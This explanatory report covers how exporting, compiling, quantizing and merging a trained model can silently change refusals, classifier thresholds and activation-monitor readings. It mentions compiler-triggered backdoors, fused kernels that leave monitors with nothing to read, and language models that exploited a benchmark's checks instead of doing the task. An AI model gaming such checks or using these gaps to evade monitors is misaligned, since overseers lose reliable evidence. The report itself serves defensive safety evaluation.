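# Preserving safety-relevant behaviour when tools convert, compile or compress a trained AI model

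## What do conversion and optimisation tools do to a trained model?

A trained AI model is a large collection of numbers, together with instructions for combining them with an input. Developers usually evaluate a model in one form and run it in another, after software has rewritten it to fit a particular chip, take up less memory or respond faster. Any software that does this is a transformation tool. Exporters write the model into another file format, compilers reorganise its operations, quantizers store its numbers in fewer bits, pruners remove some of those numbers, and mergers blend two models into one. The original model is the version that developers evaluated. The converted model is the version that the tool produces and users interact with, and a build is one particular converted file.

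Claims about a model's safety rest mostly on tests of the original model. Suppose a developer measures how often a chat model refuses to help with building a weapon, and a hosting company then serves a compressed copy. The company's users are talking to a model that the developer didn't measure. The difference is often harmless, but when it isn't, there may be no error message. A converted model that has lost some of its refusals still loads, writes fluent sentences and can score well on the usual benchmarks.

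### Weights, operators and rounded numbers

A trained model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The model's computation consists of operators, which are elementary steps such as multiplying two matrices or adding two lists. Operators take in and output tensors, which are arrays of numbers. The model's computation graph represents each operator as a node and each tensor that passes between operators as an edge.

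ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a widely supported open file format that holds a model in this way, and its documentation compares it to a programming language for mathematical functions. mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* shows a complete small network in the format, which takes three numbers and returns two. The network has four nodes and 26 weights, which are stored in two matrices and two short lists. The first node multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a list, the second replaces negative values with zero, the third multiplies and adds again with the other matrix and list, and the fourth maps each result into the range from 0 to 1. Larger models have the same structure with many more nodes. *PassNet* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected graphs from 100,000 public models, ranging in size from 2 to 298,441 nodes.

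The meaning of an operator can change between versions of a format, so every ONNX file carries an operator set ("opset") number that fixes which definitions apply. The ONNX specification requires software that runs ONNX files to support every operator in the declared set or reject the model.

A graph specifies that two matrices are multiplied, but not how. That depends on the kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation, or several at once, on particular hardware. Two kernels for the same operation can return slightly different answers because of how computers store fractions.

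A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent, so adding two numbers can require rounding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three decimal digits, where 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 because the exact sum, 1253.4, needs five. The rounding at each step depends on the running total, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines also shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added it up each time, and got 102 different totals.

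The three formats that matter most for language models are FP32, FP16 and BF16. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, and the other two use 16. BF16 uses more of its bits for the exponent than FP16 does, so it covers a larger range with fewer significant digits.

### One chat model on its way to users

One example of a trained model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with about 8 billion weights that Meta has released for anyone to download. Its checkpoint, the set of files saved from training, takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The weights come with a tokenizer, which cuts text into the word fragments (tokens) that the model works on, a chat template, which adds markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and stop tokens, which mark the end of a reply. At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses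 these scores to pick the next token. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score.

The first change is export. An ONNX exporter records the model's operators and weights and writes out both. The other common export format is GGUF, which the inference engine llama.cpp uses. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GGUF file holds weights and metadata, while the architecture is described in llama.cpp's own code. The engine builds the graph when it runs the model. What the model computes therefore depends on the version of the engine as well as the GGUF file.

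Compilers such as TorchInductor, XLA and TVM then rewrite the model's graph in a sequence of passes. Liu and colleagues define a pass as a matcher that finds a pattern in the graph and a rewriter that replaces it. They count a pass as valid when, for every possible input, the outputs before and after differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. This is hard to verify by testing, because a test tries only some inputs.

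Many of the rewrites are fusions, which combine several nodes into one so that the chip reads and writes memory less often. FlashAttention merges the matrix multiplications and the normalisation inside a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) into a single kernel. Whether a fusion happens can also depend on the file's opset, the version of the ONNX operator set it uses. AMD's *ONNX Model Passes* lists a pass that replaces a chain of nodes with one layer-normalisation node, but only from opset 17 onwards. The tool skips this pass for older files, so the same settings can produce different graphs from two exports of one model if only one export uses opset 17 or later.

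Tools can make these changes without altering the model file. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's engine for running ONNX files, applies its standard graph optimisations by default each time a program loads a model, unless the operator has already saved the optimised graph. A hosting company can therefore deploy a file that is byte-for-byte identical to the one the developer tested and still run a different graph.

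Quantization tools usually work on the stored weights. In llama.cpp, this takes a single command specifying the input file, output file and quantization scheme. For this model, the output file can be well under a third of the original size.

The engine then chooses kernels for the hardware, which can add further rounding. Kurt (2026) notes in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that llama.cpp's formats compress only the weights, but some of its kernels also round activations (the intermediate tensors) to 8 bits during an operation. The browser graphics interface WebGPU has no BF16 type, so the browser engine WebLLM, as Levine and colleagues found in its code, reinterprets BF16 weights as other types at run time.

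Last, a serving engine such as vLLM groups requests from many users into batches. The order in which the kernels add numbers can depend on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines identifies this as the main reason the same prompt can get different replies from the same endpoint, even with greedy decoding.

### Three classes of transformation

The most useful way to sort transformations is by what the tool's developer intends each one to preserve, because that determines what kind of evidence can show that nothing went wrong.

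Class 1 contains changes that are exact in real arithmetic, meaning that the graphs before and after the change would compute the same function if no number needed rounding. Suppose one node computes 3x + 1 and the next doubles the result and adds 5. Since 2(3x + 1) + 5 = 6x + 7, a tool can replace both nodes with one that stores the weights 6 and 7. ONNX Runtime does this when it folds a normalisation step into the preceding convolution. Class 1 also includes correct exports and constant folding, which computes in advance any part of the graph that doesn't depend on the input.

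Adapter folding is also in Class 1. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds beside a large matrix W, commonly as a product of two thin matrices B and A. A tool can fold the adapter into W because Wx + B(Ax) = (W + BA)x.

Merging an adapter into the base weights preserves the output in real arithmetic, but rounding the merged weights can change it. For example, a model might have two base weights, 1.23 and −1.23, an adapter that adds 0.004 to each, and two inputs of 1. If the adapter is kept separate, the base contributes 0 to the output and the adapter contributes 0.008. Merging gives weights of 1.234 and −1.226, which become 1.23 and −1.23 when stored with three significant digits. The output is then 0, so the adapter's whole contribution is lost. If the adapter carried safety fine-tuning, its effect would be lost too.

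Class 2 covers the same function computed in another order or another precision. The sum with 10²⁰ is the smallest example. Casting a model from BF16 to FP16 also belongs here, since the intent is to keep the same model. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six language models in BF16 and FP16 on identical hardware with greedy decoding. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs in the two formats. A single changed token can change the rest of the output, since every later token depends on it.

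Du and colleagues traced the changes to steps with a tiny margin between the top two scores. In a test with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the median margin was about 0.00001 where outputs diverged and about 5.9 where they agreed. Of the 59 diverging prompts, 30 had an exact tie. This suggests that rounding mostly affects near-ties and is less likely to change decisions with a wide margin, but the test does not show how wide the margins of safety decisions are.

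Outputs can differ in text and still give the same result. On a set of programming problems, only 26% of the outputs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct matched token for token, but 98% had the same pass-or-fail outcome. On school mathematics, however, the same model's answers changed between right and wrong on 19% of prompts. Higher numerical precision reduces this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports near-zero variance in FP32 for greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, though FP32 needs twice the memory.

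Class 3 covers quantization, pruning and merging, which deliberately change the model's function. The tool's developer hopes that the new function is close enough to the old one, but has no equation to show that it is.

Q4_0, one of llama.cpp's older four-bit formats, stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, with one scale shared by 32 neighbouring weights. The eight weights below come from one such group. The largest in magnitude is −0.80, and a scale of 0.1 maps it to exactly −8.

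| Original weight | −0.80 | 0.33 | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.57 | −0.26 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 0.1 and rounded | −8 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 6 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| Code in the file (add 8) | 0 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Restored weight | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Error | 0 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The code library *oxillama-quant 0.1.0* describes a format that stores 32 weights in 18 bytes instead of 64, using 2 bytes for the scale and 16 for the codes. This works out to 4.5 bits per weight.

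How much the errors change an output depends on the input. If all eight inputs are 1, the original weights sum to 0.32 and the restored ones to 0.30, a difference of only 0.02, because most of the errors cancel. If the inputs instead match the signs of the errors, +1 where the error is positive and −1 where it is negative, none of the errors cancel and the output is off by 0.20, ten times as much. An average over ordinary inputs can therefore miss the worst-affected ones.

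Groups are kept small because the weights in a group share a scale, so one unusually large weight makes the others less precise. If the −0.80 in the example were −8.0, the scale would have to grow to 1.0. Six of the other seven weights would then round to zero, and 0.57 would round to 1. In a smaller group, fewer weights would be affected. The newer K-quant formats, from the same project, therefore split super-blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups, give each group its own scale, and compress the scales too. Kurt gives the standard approximation that each added bit cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter.

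Pruning the same group might set the two smallest weights, 0.04 and 0.07, to zero. Merging would combine each weight with its counterpart in a second model, for example by averaging 0.33 and 0.11 to get 0.22.

A tool's label is not enough to determine its class. ONNX Runtime's documentation lists attention fusion as a graph optimisation, alongside rewrites it calls semantics-preserving, but on NVIDIA and AMD graphics chips the fusion uses an approximation, so it belongs in Class 3. The documentation's evidence that the approximations are harmless is one pair of scores on one question-answering benchmark, 87.05 against 87.03.

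### Who makes the changes

The model developer has the original weights, the training data and the safety tests. It may publish its own compressed versions, and may even train the model for a particular low-bit format. But once it releases open weights, it knows little about what other people build from them.

Volunteers write transformation tools, as do hardware makers such as AMD. Kurt describes llama.cpp's formats as largely the product of GitHub discussions, code contributions and informal benchmark reports, without formal descriptions or peer-reviewed evaluation. Whoever writes a tool can test it only on existing models, but people will also run it on models released later. Language models have begun to write passes as well. While developing a benchmark for this task, Liu and colleagues found that 29% to 50% of submissions from leading models exploited the checks in some way, for instance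 by calling the existing operation instead of rewriting it.

People also upload compressed copies of models. Levine and colleagues counted 177,691 GGUF models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, and 41,632 in ONNX format. An uploader can see the input weights and the output file, but the developer's refusal tests are often private, and the quantizing command runs without any such tests.

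The hosting company chooses the engine, kernels, precision and batching, and the user sees only the replies. Only the host sees live traffic, but it may not know which differences matter for safety. It may not have made every choice deliberately either. Du and colleagues point out that a library default or a configuration flag can cause one copy of a service to run in BF16 and another in FP16.

Little is recorded about the chain of tools a model has passed through. An ONNX file has one field for the name of the tool that generated it and another for that tool's version. If a model has passed through three tools, those fields cover only one of them, and the other two appear only when somebody has added them to the free-form metadata.

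### What can be lost

Safety-relevant behaviour is the set of outputs and internal signals that a safety claim about a model depends on. For a deployed chat system, it includes at least the following.

- Refusals, where the model declines to help with a harmful request. The reverse counts too: a converted model that starts to refuse harmless questions has also changed.
- The decisions of safety classifiers, separate models that label a prompt or a reply as harmful or not. Hosts convert and compress these as well, often harder than the main model, because they run on every message.
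- Calibrated thresholds. Say a system blocks any message that scores above 0.80. If conversion moves one harmful message from 0.81 to 0.79, the message gets through, even if the classifier still ranks every message in the same order as before.
- The readings of monitors attached to internal activations. A simple monitor multiplies the activations at one layer by a fixed list of numbers and raises an alarm when the result is high. Rounding shifts the reading. Fusion can do worse, since a fused kernel may never write the intermediate tensor to memory, and then the monitor has nothing to read.
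- The parts around the weights: tokenizer, chat template, stop tokens and, for images or audio, the preprocessing. An export can carry over every weight perfectly and still drop the marker that opened each user turn during safety training. The model then receives prompts in a form that this training never covered.

Tool makers and uploaders check their work, mostly by measuring accuracy. Kurt's study, a careful example, compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 16 bits with 13 compressed versions on five benchmarks and on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. The popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M made the file 69% smaller with only small losses on these measures. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 63.50 to 62.43, its score on the mathematics set GSM8K from 77.63 to 77.41, and its perplexity from 7.32 to 7.56. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, common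 sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness, but none measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, so a build that had lost every refusal could, in principle, get the same scores.

Perplexity does not determine even a model's accuracy. Three of Kurt's 5-bit builds have the same perplexity, 7.43, but their GSM8K scores range from 75.66 to 79.08. Kurt adds that perplexity does not fully characterise safety-relevant behaviour, which seems an understatement.

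Averages also hide changes that cancel out. If conversion turns 20 right answers in a thousand into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same even though 40 answers have changed. Safety changes are even harder to see in an average when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, losing every refusal moves an average over all requests by a tenth of a percentage point.

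A benchmark's format can also hide damage. A multiple-choice test usually compares the scores that the model assigns to the printed options. The model never writes a reply, so the test doesn't check whether it stops or refuses correctly. Even a test that generates text can bypass the broken parts. Du and colleagues computed their accuracy figures without a system prompt or chat template. That is a reasonable way to study rounding, but a build with a broken template would have received the same score as an intact one.

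## What can it mean that a converted model behaves the same?

Two models can perform equally well on benchmarks and still refuse different requests, so "behaves the same" needs a definition before anyone can test or prove it. There are at least eight possible definitions, listed in the table below roughly from strongest to weakest. M is the original model, C is the converted one, and X is the set of all inputs they accept. M(x) is the list of scores the original model computes for an input x, and Mᵢ(x) is the score of option i. The options are labels if the model is a classifier and tokens if it is a language model.

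| Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|
| Bit-identical outputs | C(x) and M(x) consist of the same bits, for every x in X |
| Real-arithmetic equivalence | C*(x) = M*(x) for every x in X, where the star means exact arithmetic without rounding |
| Outputs within ε on a stated input set S | −ε ≤ Cᵢ(x) − Mᵢ(x) ≤ ε for every option i and every x in S |
| Decision equivalence on all inputs | argmax C(x) = argmax M(x) for every x in X |
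| Decision equivalence on a tested sample T | argmax C(x) = argmax M(x) for every x in T |
| Equal output distributions | Pr[C replies y] = Pr[M replies y] for every reply y, with prompts drawn from a population D |
| Preservation of a named property φ | if φ(M) is true, then φ(C) is true |
| Safety rate no worse than a stated margin m | r(C) ≥ r(M) − m |

The argmax of a list is the position of its highest score, so argmax M(x) is the option that the original model picks. This definition needs a rule for ties. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) resolve ties by choosing the option listed first. Du and colleagues found exact ties in practice with TinyLlama.

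The stated set S can be infinite, for example every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a certain amount per pixel. T is a finite list of inputs that somebody has run. A named property might be "refuses every prompt on this list". The rate r might be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, and m is then the non-inferiority margin, the largest drop in r that the developer declares acceptable before running the test.

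### Why the bits usually change

A 32-bit float keeps 24 significant binary digits, so around 10⁸ the numbers it can store are 8 apart, and 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. This makes (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ equal 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1. This dependence on grouping, which the earlier sum with 10²⁰ also showed, is called non-associativity.

Numbers inside a model rarely differ this much in size, but 16-bit formats lose digits at much smaller differences. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 to that rounds up to about 1.0078, the next BF16 number above 1. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first rounds to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.0. In FP32, both orders give the same answer.

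Conversion changes the order or grouping of operations in several ways. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows a two-operator model that computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0. The compiler TVM simplifies this to 0.1x + 0.2, which takes fewer operations but rounds at different points. Kernels add further variation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists sources including the block size of a matrix multiplication and split-K, a technique that cuts one long sum into parts, adds up each part in parallel and then combines the results.

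Outputs can be bit-identical when the order of operations stays fixed. Du and colleagues got bit-identical outputs from repeated runs within one number format. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving engine whose kernels split a sum the same way whatever the batch size. But a compiler or exporter usually changes the operations on purpose, which leaves little reason to expect bit-identical outputs.

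Bit-identity can also appear by accident. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in BF16 on inputs one at a time and then in batches, and compared the gap between the top two scores. Batching never changed the gap for 512-token inputs. For 384-token inputs, it changed the gap at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 and 16, but at none in batches of 32. Someone who tested only 512-token inputs would have concluded that batching had no effect on this model.

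### Which meanings imply which

Bit-identity implies every other meaning in the table except real-arithmetic equivalence. For example, a graph that returns 10⁸ + x and one that always returns 10⁸ produce the same bits in FP32 when x is between 0 and 1, but they are different functions in real arithmetic.

Equivalence in real arithmetic does not by itself imply any of the other meanings. Suppose x is a harm score between 0 and 1, and a system blocks any message that scores above 0.80. A tool replaces x with (10⁸ + x) − 10⁸, which is the same function in exact arithmetic. In FP32 the new graph returns 0 for every message, so the system blocks nothing. No sensible tool would make this change, but it shows that a proof in real arithmetic needs a bound on the rounding error.

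Two models' outputs can be within ε of each other and still give different decisions, because a small change can reverse a near-tie. The decision can also stay the same when the output changes by more than ε. If a classifier's harm score for a message falls from 0.95 to 0.60, its top label is still "harmful", but the message now gets past a filter set at 0.80. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends ε-equivalence for networks that output a quantity and decision equivalence for classifiers. By that standard, a safety classifier with a calibrated threshold needs ε-equivalence, because its score is used as a quantity. An activation monitor also needs ε-equivalence, but for an internal tensor, which none of the formulas covers unless the developer treats that tensor as an output.

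Decision equivalence on all inputs implies decision equivalence on any sample, and it preserves every property and rate that depends only on the decisions. It also implies equal output distributions when the software always picks the top option, but not when the software draws tokens at random according to their scores, because two models can agree on the most likely token and still give it different probabilities.

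None of these implications holds in reverse. Models that agree on a sample may still differ on other inputs. Equal distributions, like equal accuracy, can hide changes that cancel out, for instance when the converted model stops refusing one prompt and starts refusing another. A stricter definition that requires equal distributions for each prompt would rule this out.

The formula for preserving a named property applies only if φ(M) is true, so it places no requirement on the converted model when the original lacks the property. If φ is "refuses all 500 prompts on this list" and the original refuses 499, then a converted model that refuses none of them still satisfies the formula. It is safer to state the property prompt by prompt, requiring the converted model to refuse every harmful prompt that the original refuses. This still allows the converted model to refuse harmful prompts that the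 original answers.

Some definitions of "the same" weaken over a chain of tools. Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out that decision equivalence is transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), but closeness within ε need not be. If an exporter, a compiler and a quantizer each move the scores by up to 0.01, the final scores can be 0.03 away from the original ones. Drops in refusal rate can add up in the same way. Three conversions can each pass a test that allows a drop of one percentage point, yet lose three points together. Testers therefore need to compare the final build with the original model, not only with the previous tool's output.

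### When does a changed score change a decision?

Suppose a conversion changes no score by more than d. Let a be the score of the top option and b the score of any rival. After conversion, the top option scores at least a − d and the rival at most b + d. The top option stays ahead if a − d > b + d, or a − b > 2d. The runner-up is the closest rival, so the decision stays the same whenever the margin between the top option and the runner-up exceeds 2d.

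As a made-up example, say a model's first token in reply to a harmful request is either "Sorry", with a score of 4.10, or "Sure", with 4.07, so the margin is 0.03. If conversion changes each score by at most d, the margin can shrink by at most 2d. When d is 0.01, that is 0.02, so "Sorry" still scores higher, by 4.09 to 4.08 in the worst case. When d is 0.02, the margin can shrink by 0.04. In the worst case "Sorry" falls to 4.08 and "Sure" rises to 4.09, so the model may start its reply with "Sure".

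A fixed threshold needs only half the margin, because the threshold doesn't move. A harm score more than d away from the threshold stays on the same side.

The margin condition is sufficient but not necessary for a decision to stay the same. If a conversion raised every score by 0.5, d would be 0.5 and most decisions would fail the condition, even though none would change. Du and colleagues show that a token flips exactly when some competitor gains more on the top option than the original gap between them. Checking this requires the scores from both models, while the margin condition requires only the original scores and a value for d.

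Measurements fit this explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared single inputs with batches of 32 over 32,640 steps of Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16. The top token changed at 62 steps, all with margins below 0.05, although only 4.3% of all steps had margins that small. In a separate comparison of formats, they counted no flips in FP32, 45 in FP16 and 320 in BF16. The disturbance was eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected from BF16's three fewer binary digits of precision, and it produced about seven times as many flips. Flips should increase roughly in proportion to the disturbance if the margins of near-ties are spread evenly near zero. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) develops this relation into a statistical model.

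Finding a d that holds for every input is difficult. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty use the 99.9th percentile of the changes they measured, so about one step in a thousand moves by more than their d. (They measure the change in the gap, which combines the movements of both scores, so requiring twice that amount is somewhat conservative.) Their d is good enough for reducing flips but not for guaranteeing a decision. They also trained models to keep wider margins, which cut flips on school mathematics problems by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips occurred at the same typical margin as before.

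### How one changed token alters a reply

Once the original and converted models pick different tokens, they are continuing different texts. Later tokens can then differ even without a near-tie between candidates, because the models' inputs differ.

Yuan and colleagues report that one model, running in BF16, gave two different answers to the same question. Where the answers diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In the other run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The lead of almost six percentage points in the first run corresponds to a difference of only about 0.125 in the raw scores. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for scores of that size a single rounding step could remove the lead.

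Small flip rates add up over a long reply. At the rate of 62 in 32,640, a 300-token reply would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one flip, if the steps are independent. Of the 59 diverging TinyLlama outputs in Du and colleagues' test, 24 also differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens.

Final answers can change too. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, in BF16 under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each answer that switches between right and wrong moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

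Many of these changes don't matter for safety. "I can't help with that" and "I'm unable to assist" are different texts but both are refusals, while a flip from "Sorry" to "Sure" could change whether the model refuses. Most safety claims therefore don't require token-for-token equality, and a named property or a safety rate is often a closer match to the claim. Someone then has to decide which replies count as refusals, which isn't necessary when checking for bit-identity.

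### What agreement on a sample shows

Decision equivalence on all inputs is hard to establish. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved that deciding it is coNP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. They propose a weaker notion that takes the network's confidence into account, and their tool can verify it over larger parts of the input space. Most developers instead compare the original and converted models on a sample of inputs.

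Chen and colleagues distinguish three definitions. *Semantic equivalence* requires the original and the compiled model to compute the same scores on every input. Rounding alone can break this equivalence, even if the compiler's rewrite is exact in real arithmetic. *Decision equivalence* requires the same top label on every input. *Observable decision equivalence* requires the same top label only on a finite subset of inputs, usually a random sample.

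Chen and colleagues tested three compilers: PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime. They used each to compile three image classifiers (a small convolutional network, a VGG network and a ResNet34) for an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip. For each of the 18 combinations, they ran 100 random test images through the original and compiled models. The scores differed in every combination, with the largest deviation in each between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, but no label changed. Chen and colleagues concluded that the deviations were too small to affect the models' decisions.

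Their later figures show that this claim was too strong. On the full test sets, unmodified models agreed with their compiled versions on 99.94% to 100% of images. Agreement was lowest for ResNet34 compiled with PyTorch for the graphics chip, which had shown no changes on 100 images. With 10,000 test images, 99.94% agreement means about six changed labels. At that rate, a random sample of 100 images would contain none about 94% of the time.

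The sample probably also missed the largest deviations. For this combination, the largest deviation among the 100 images was about two billionths. If no other image had a larger one, a label could change only where the margin was below about five billionths, and it is very unlikely that six of 10,000 images would have margins that small. Unless the two experiments differed in some other way, the conversion must have changed the scores for a few images much more than for any image in the sample. A value of d taken from a small sample can therefore be far too low.

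Chen and colleagues then searched for images that a model would label differently after compilation. They took the 100 most-downloaded image classifiers on Hugging Face, including a Microsoft model with more than 220 million downloads, and compiled them with PyTorch for a graphics chip. Starting from ordinary photographs, they adjusted the pixels step by step to bring the top two scores as close together as possible, and checked whether the original and compiled models chose different labels. When the labels differed, they kept replacing the least important pixel values with random ones as long as the labels differed in at least 80% of trials.

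The search succeeded for 31 of the 100 models, so those 31 don't have decision equivalence on all inputs. The other 69 may or may not have it, since the search can miss near-ties and the 80% requirement excludes isolated flips. Chen and colleagues hadn't altered any of the models, though they also show that an attacker can build one whose decisions change after compilation. The inputs that the search constructed have thousands of random pixel values, and few people upload photographs like that, so the result is weak evidence of how often users would run into such inputs.

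Testing a random sample of inputs can estimate how often conversion changes a model's decisions on inputs of the same kind. It can't show that conversion never changes a decision, and it provides little evidence about inputs that somebody has searched for. This matters more for safety than for ordinary accuracy, because people who want a harmful answer often rewrite a prompt many times until one version works. A sample of ordinary conversations contains few such prompts, and they may well be the ones where the model is closest to switching between refusing and complying.

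## How do conversion tools and compilers introduce silent errors?

Rounding changes a model's scores even when every tool works as intended. Tools also have bugs, which can change scores by any amount, so a wide margin between the top two options doesn't protect against them. A silent error produces a converted model that loads and runs but returns wrong numbers, so developers are slower to notice it than a bug that crashes the tool or produces a file that won't load.

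Silent errors are possible because the software that runs a model checks little beyond the shape and number type of each tensor. If a bug leaves both unchanged, every operator still gets an input it can process. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of high-priority bug reports for PyTorch, a framework for building and running models. Of the 296 reports, 57 concerned wrong outputs from models compiled with torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, almost as many as concerned the compiler crashing.

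### Kinds of defect

Many operators have settings, called attributes, that a tool can misread. In PyTorch, for example, a dimension number of −1 means the last dimension. Li and colleagues describe a compiler bug involving diag_embed, an operator that places a list of numbers on the diagonal of a larger array. The compiler replaces this operator with several simpler ones, but the code that did this mishandled negative dimension numbers and inserted a new axis at the end of the array instead of the start.

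Layout errors arise because computer memory is one long row of cells, and software must track how a table is laid out in it. Suppose a table has two columns, one holding 0, 1, 2 and the other 5, 6, 7. Stored column by column, it fills six cells with 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, and the second column starts at the fourth cell. Code that tries to read the second column but starts at the second cell gets 1, 2, 5. One torch.compile bug had this effect, and it raised no error because every cell held a valid number.

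Some frameworks put an image's colour channels first and others put them last, so converters insert transposes, which reorder the axes. If a transpose also swaps height and width, a square image keeps its shape and no shape check fails. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) reports ambiguous transposes, wrong input sizes and missing padding among the faults in converted image models. Padding is the border of zeros that a convolution adds around an image. Without it, the output shrinks, but this may raise no error because many image networks later average over all positions, which works for any height and width.

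The meaning of an operator can also depend on the file's opset. Before opset 13, ONNX's softmax operator, which turns scores into probabilities, normalised over the chosen axis and all later axes together. Since opset 13, it has normalised over the chosen axis only. For a 1 × 2 × 2 tensor of zeros with the axis set to 1, the old definition returns 0.25 everywhere and the new one returns 0.5. An exporter that copies the operator and its axis setting but declares the wrong opset changes the probabilities but not the tensor's shape.

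An unsound rewrite replaces part of the graph with something that isn't equivalent even in real arithmetic. Li and colleagues found one in constant folding, which is normally a Class 1 change. The model added 1 to each entry of a table of complex numbers that were all 1. Each result should have been 2, but the compiled model returned 2 + i.

The compiler can also reuse a graph that no longer applies. To save time, torch.compile stores compiled graphs and runs checks before reusing one. In one bug, the checks did not cover a counter inside the model. The model should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 on six successive calls but returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, so a test that called it only four times would have missed the error.

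Precision mix-ups occur when a tool computes part of the graph in a number format the developer did not expect. Li and colleagues report a case in which torch.compile converted an intermediate tensor to FP16, which made the final output badly imprecise. In two other cases, torch.compile passed a lower-level compiler a setting that permits unsafe arithmetic shortcuts, and large inputs then gave unstable results.

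Preprocessing errors occur outside the model's graph. An image model trained on pixel values between 0 and 1 will still run without an error on values between 0 and 255, but its labels will be close to meaningless. Wrong preprocessing is one of the six fault types in *FetaFix*. The equivalent fault in a chat model is a wrong chat template.

### How often do conversions go wrong?

For *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (2023), Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues read 200 resolved bug reports about ONNX converters, half for models from PyTorch and half for models from TensorFlow, another framework. Crashes accounted for 56% of the reports, and models that ran but were wrong accounted for 33%. About three quarters of the failures arose in node conversion, the step that replaces each of the framework's operators with ONNX operators. The replacement isn't always one-to-one. For example, PyTorch's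 operator for finding the largest value in each row becomes two ONNX operators, one for the value and one for its position.

People can report only the errors they notice, so bug reports probably understate the share of silent ones. Jajal and colleagues also tried converting models themselves, using 1,761 real models that exist in both frameworks and about 3,500 synthetic networks that a program called NNSmith had assembled at random from supported operators. They compared each converted model's outputs with the original's and counted a mismatch if any number differed by 10⁻⁷ or more. Among the conversions that produced a running model, outputs mismatched in 20 of 2,593 for real models (under 1%) and 320 of 1,244 for synthetic ones (26%).

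Sequences of operators distinguished failing networks from correct ones better than individual operators, which were almost the same in both groups. Of the 320 mismatched networks, 312 contained at least one sequence that never occurred in a correct network. The converters' own test suites covered few of the sequences in failing networks, so a model with an unusual architecture is probably at greater risk than one that resembles the models in those test suites. Larger updates to the ONNX operator set correlated only weakly (0.34) with more failures, contrary to what Jajal and colleagues had expected.

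Even when one model converts successfully, another with the same architecture may fail. In the TensorFlow tests, 183 versions of the language model T5 converted and ran correctly, while 122 failed at some stage. Jajal and colleagues couldn't determine why.

Image models have done worse in some tests. *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment* (2022) measured label changes on 5,500 images. ResNet101 gave a different label for 37% of them after it was converted from PyTorch to ONNX, then to TensorFlow, then to TensorFlow Lite, a format for phones and other small devices. By contrast, changing the optimisation level of the compiler TVM changed no labels in any of the four models tested, even at a level that allows violations of the floating-point standard. *FetaFix*, a later paper by the same group, tested 36 conversions of three image models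 between four frameworks. Eleven produced a model that failed to run, and 15 produced one that changed labels.

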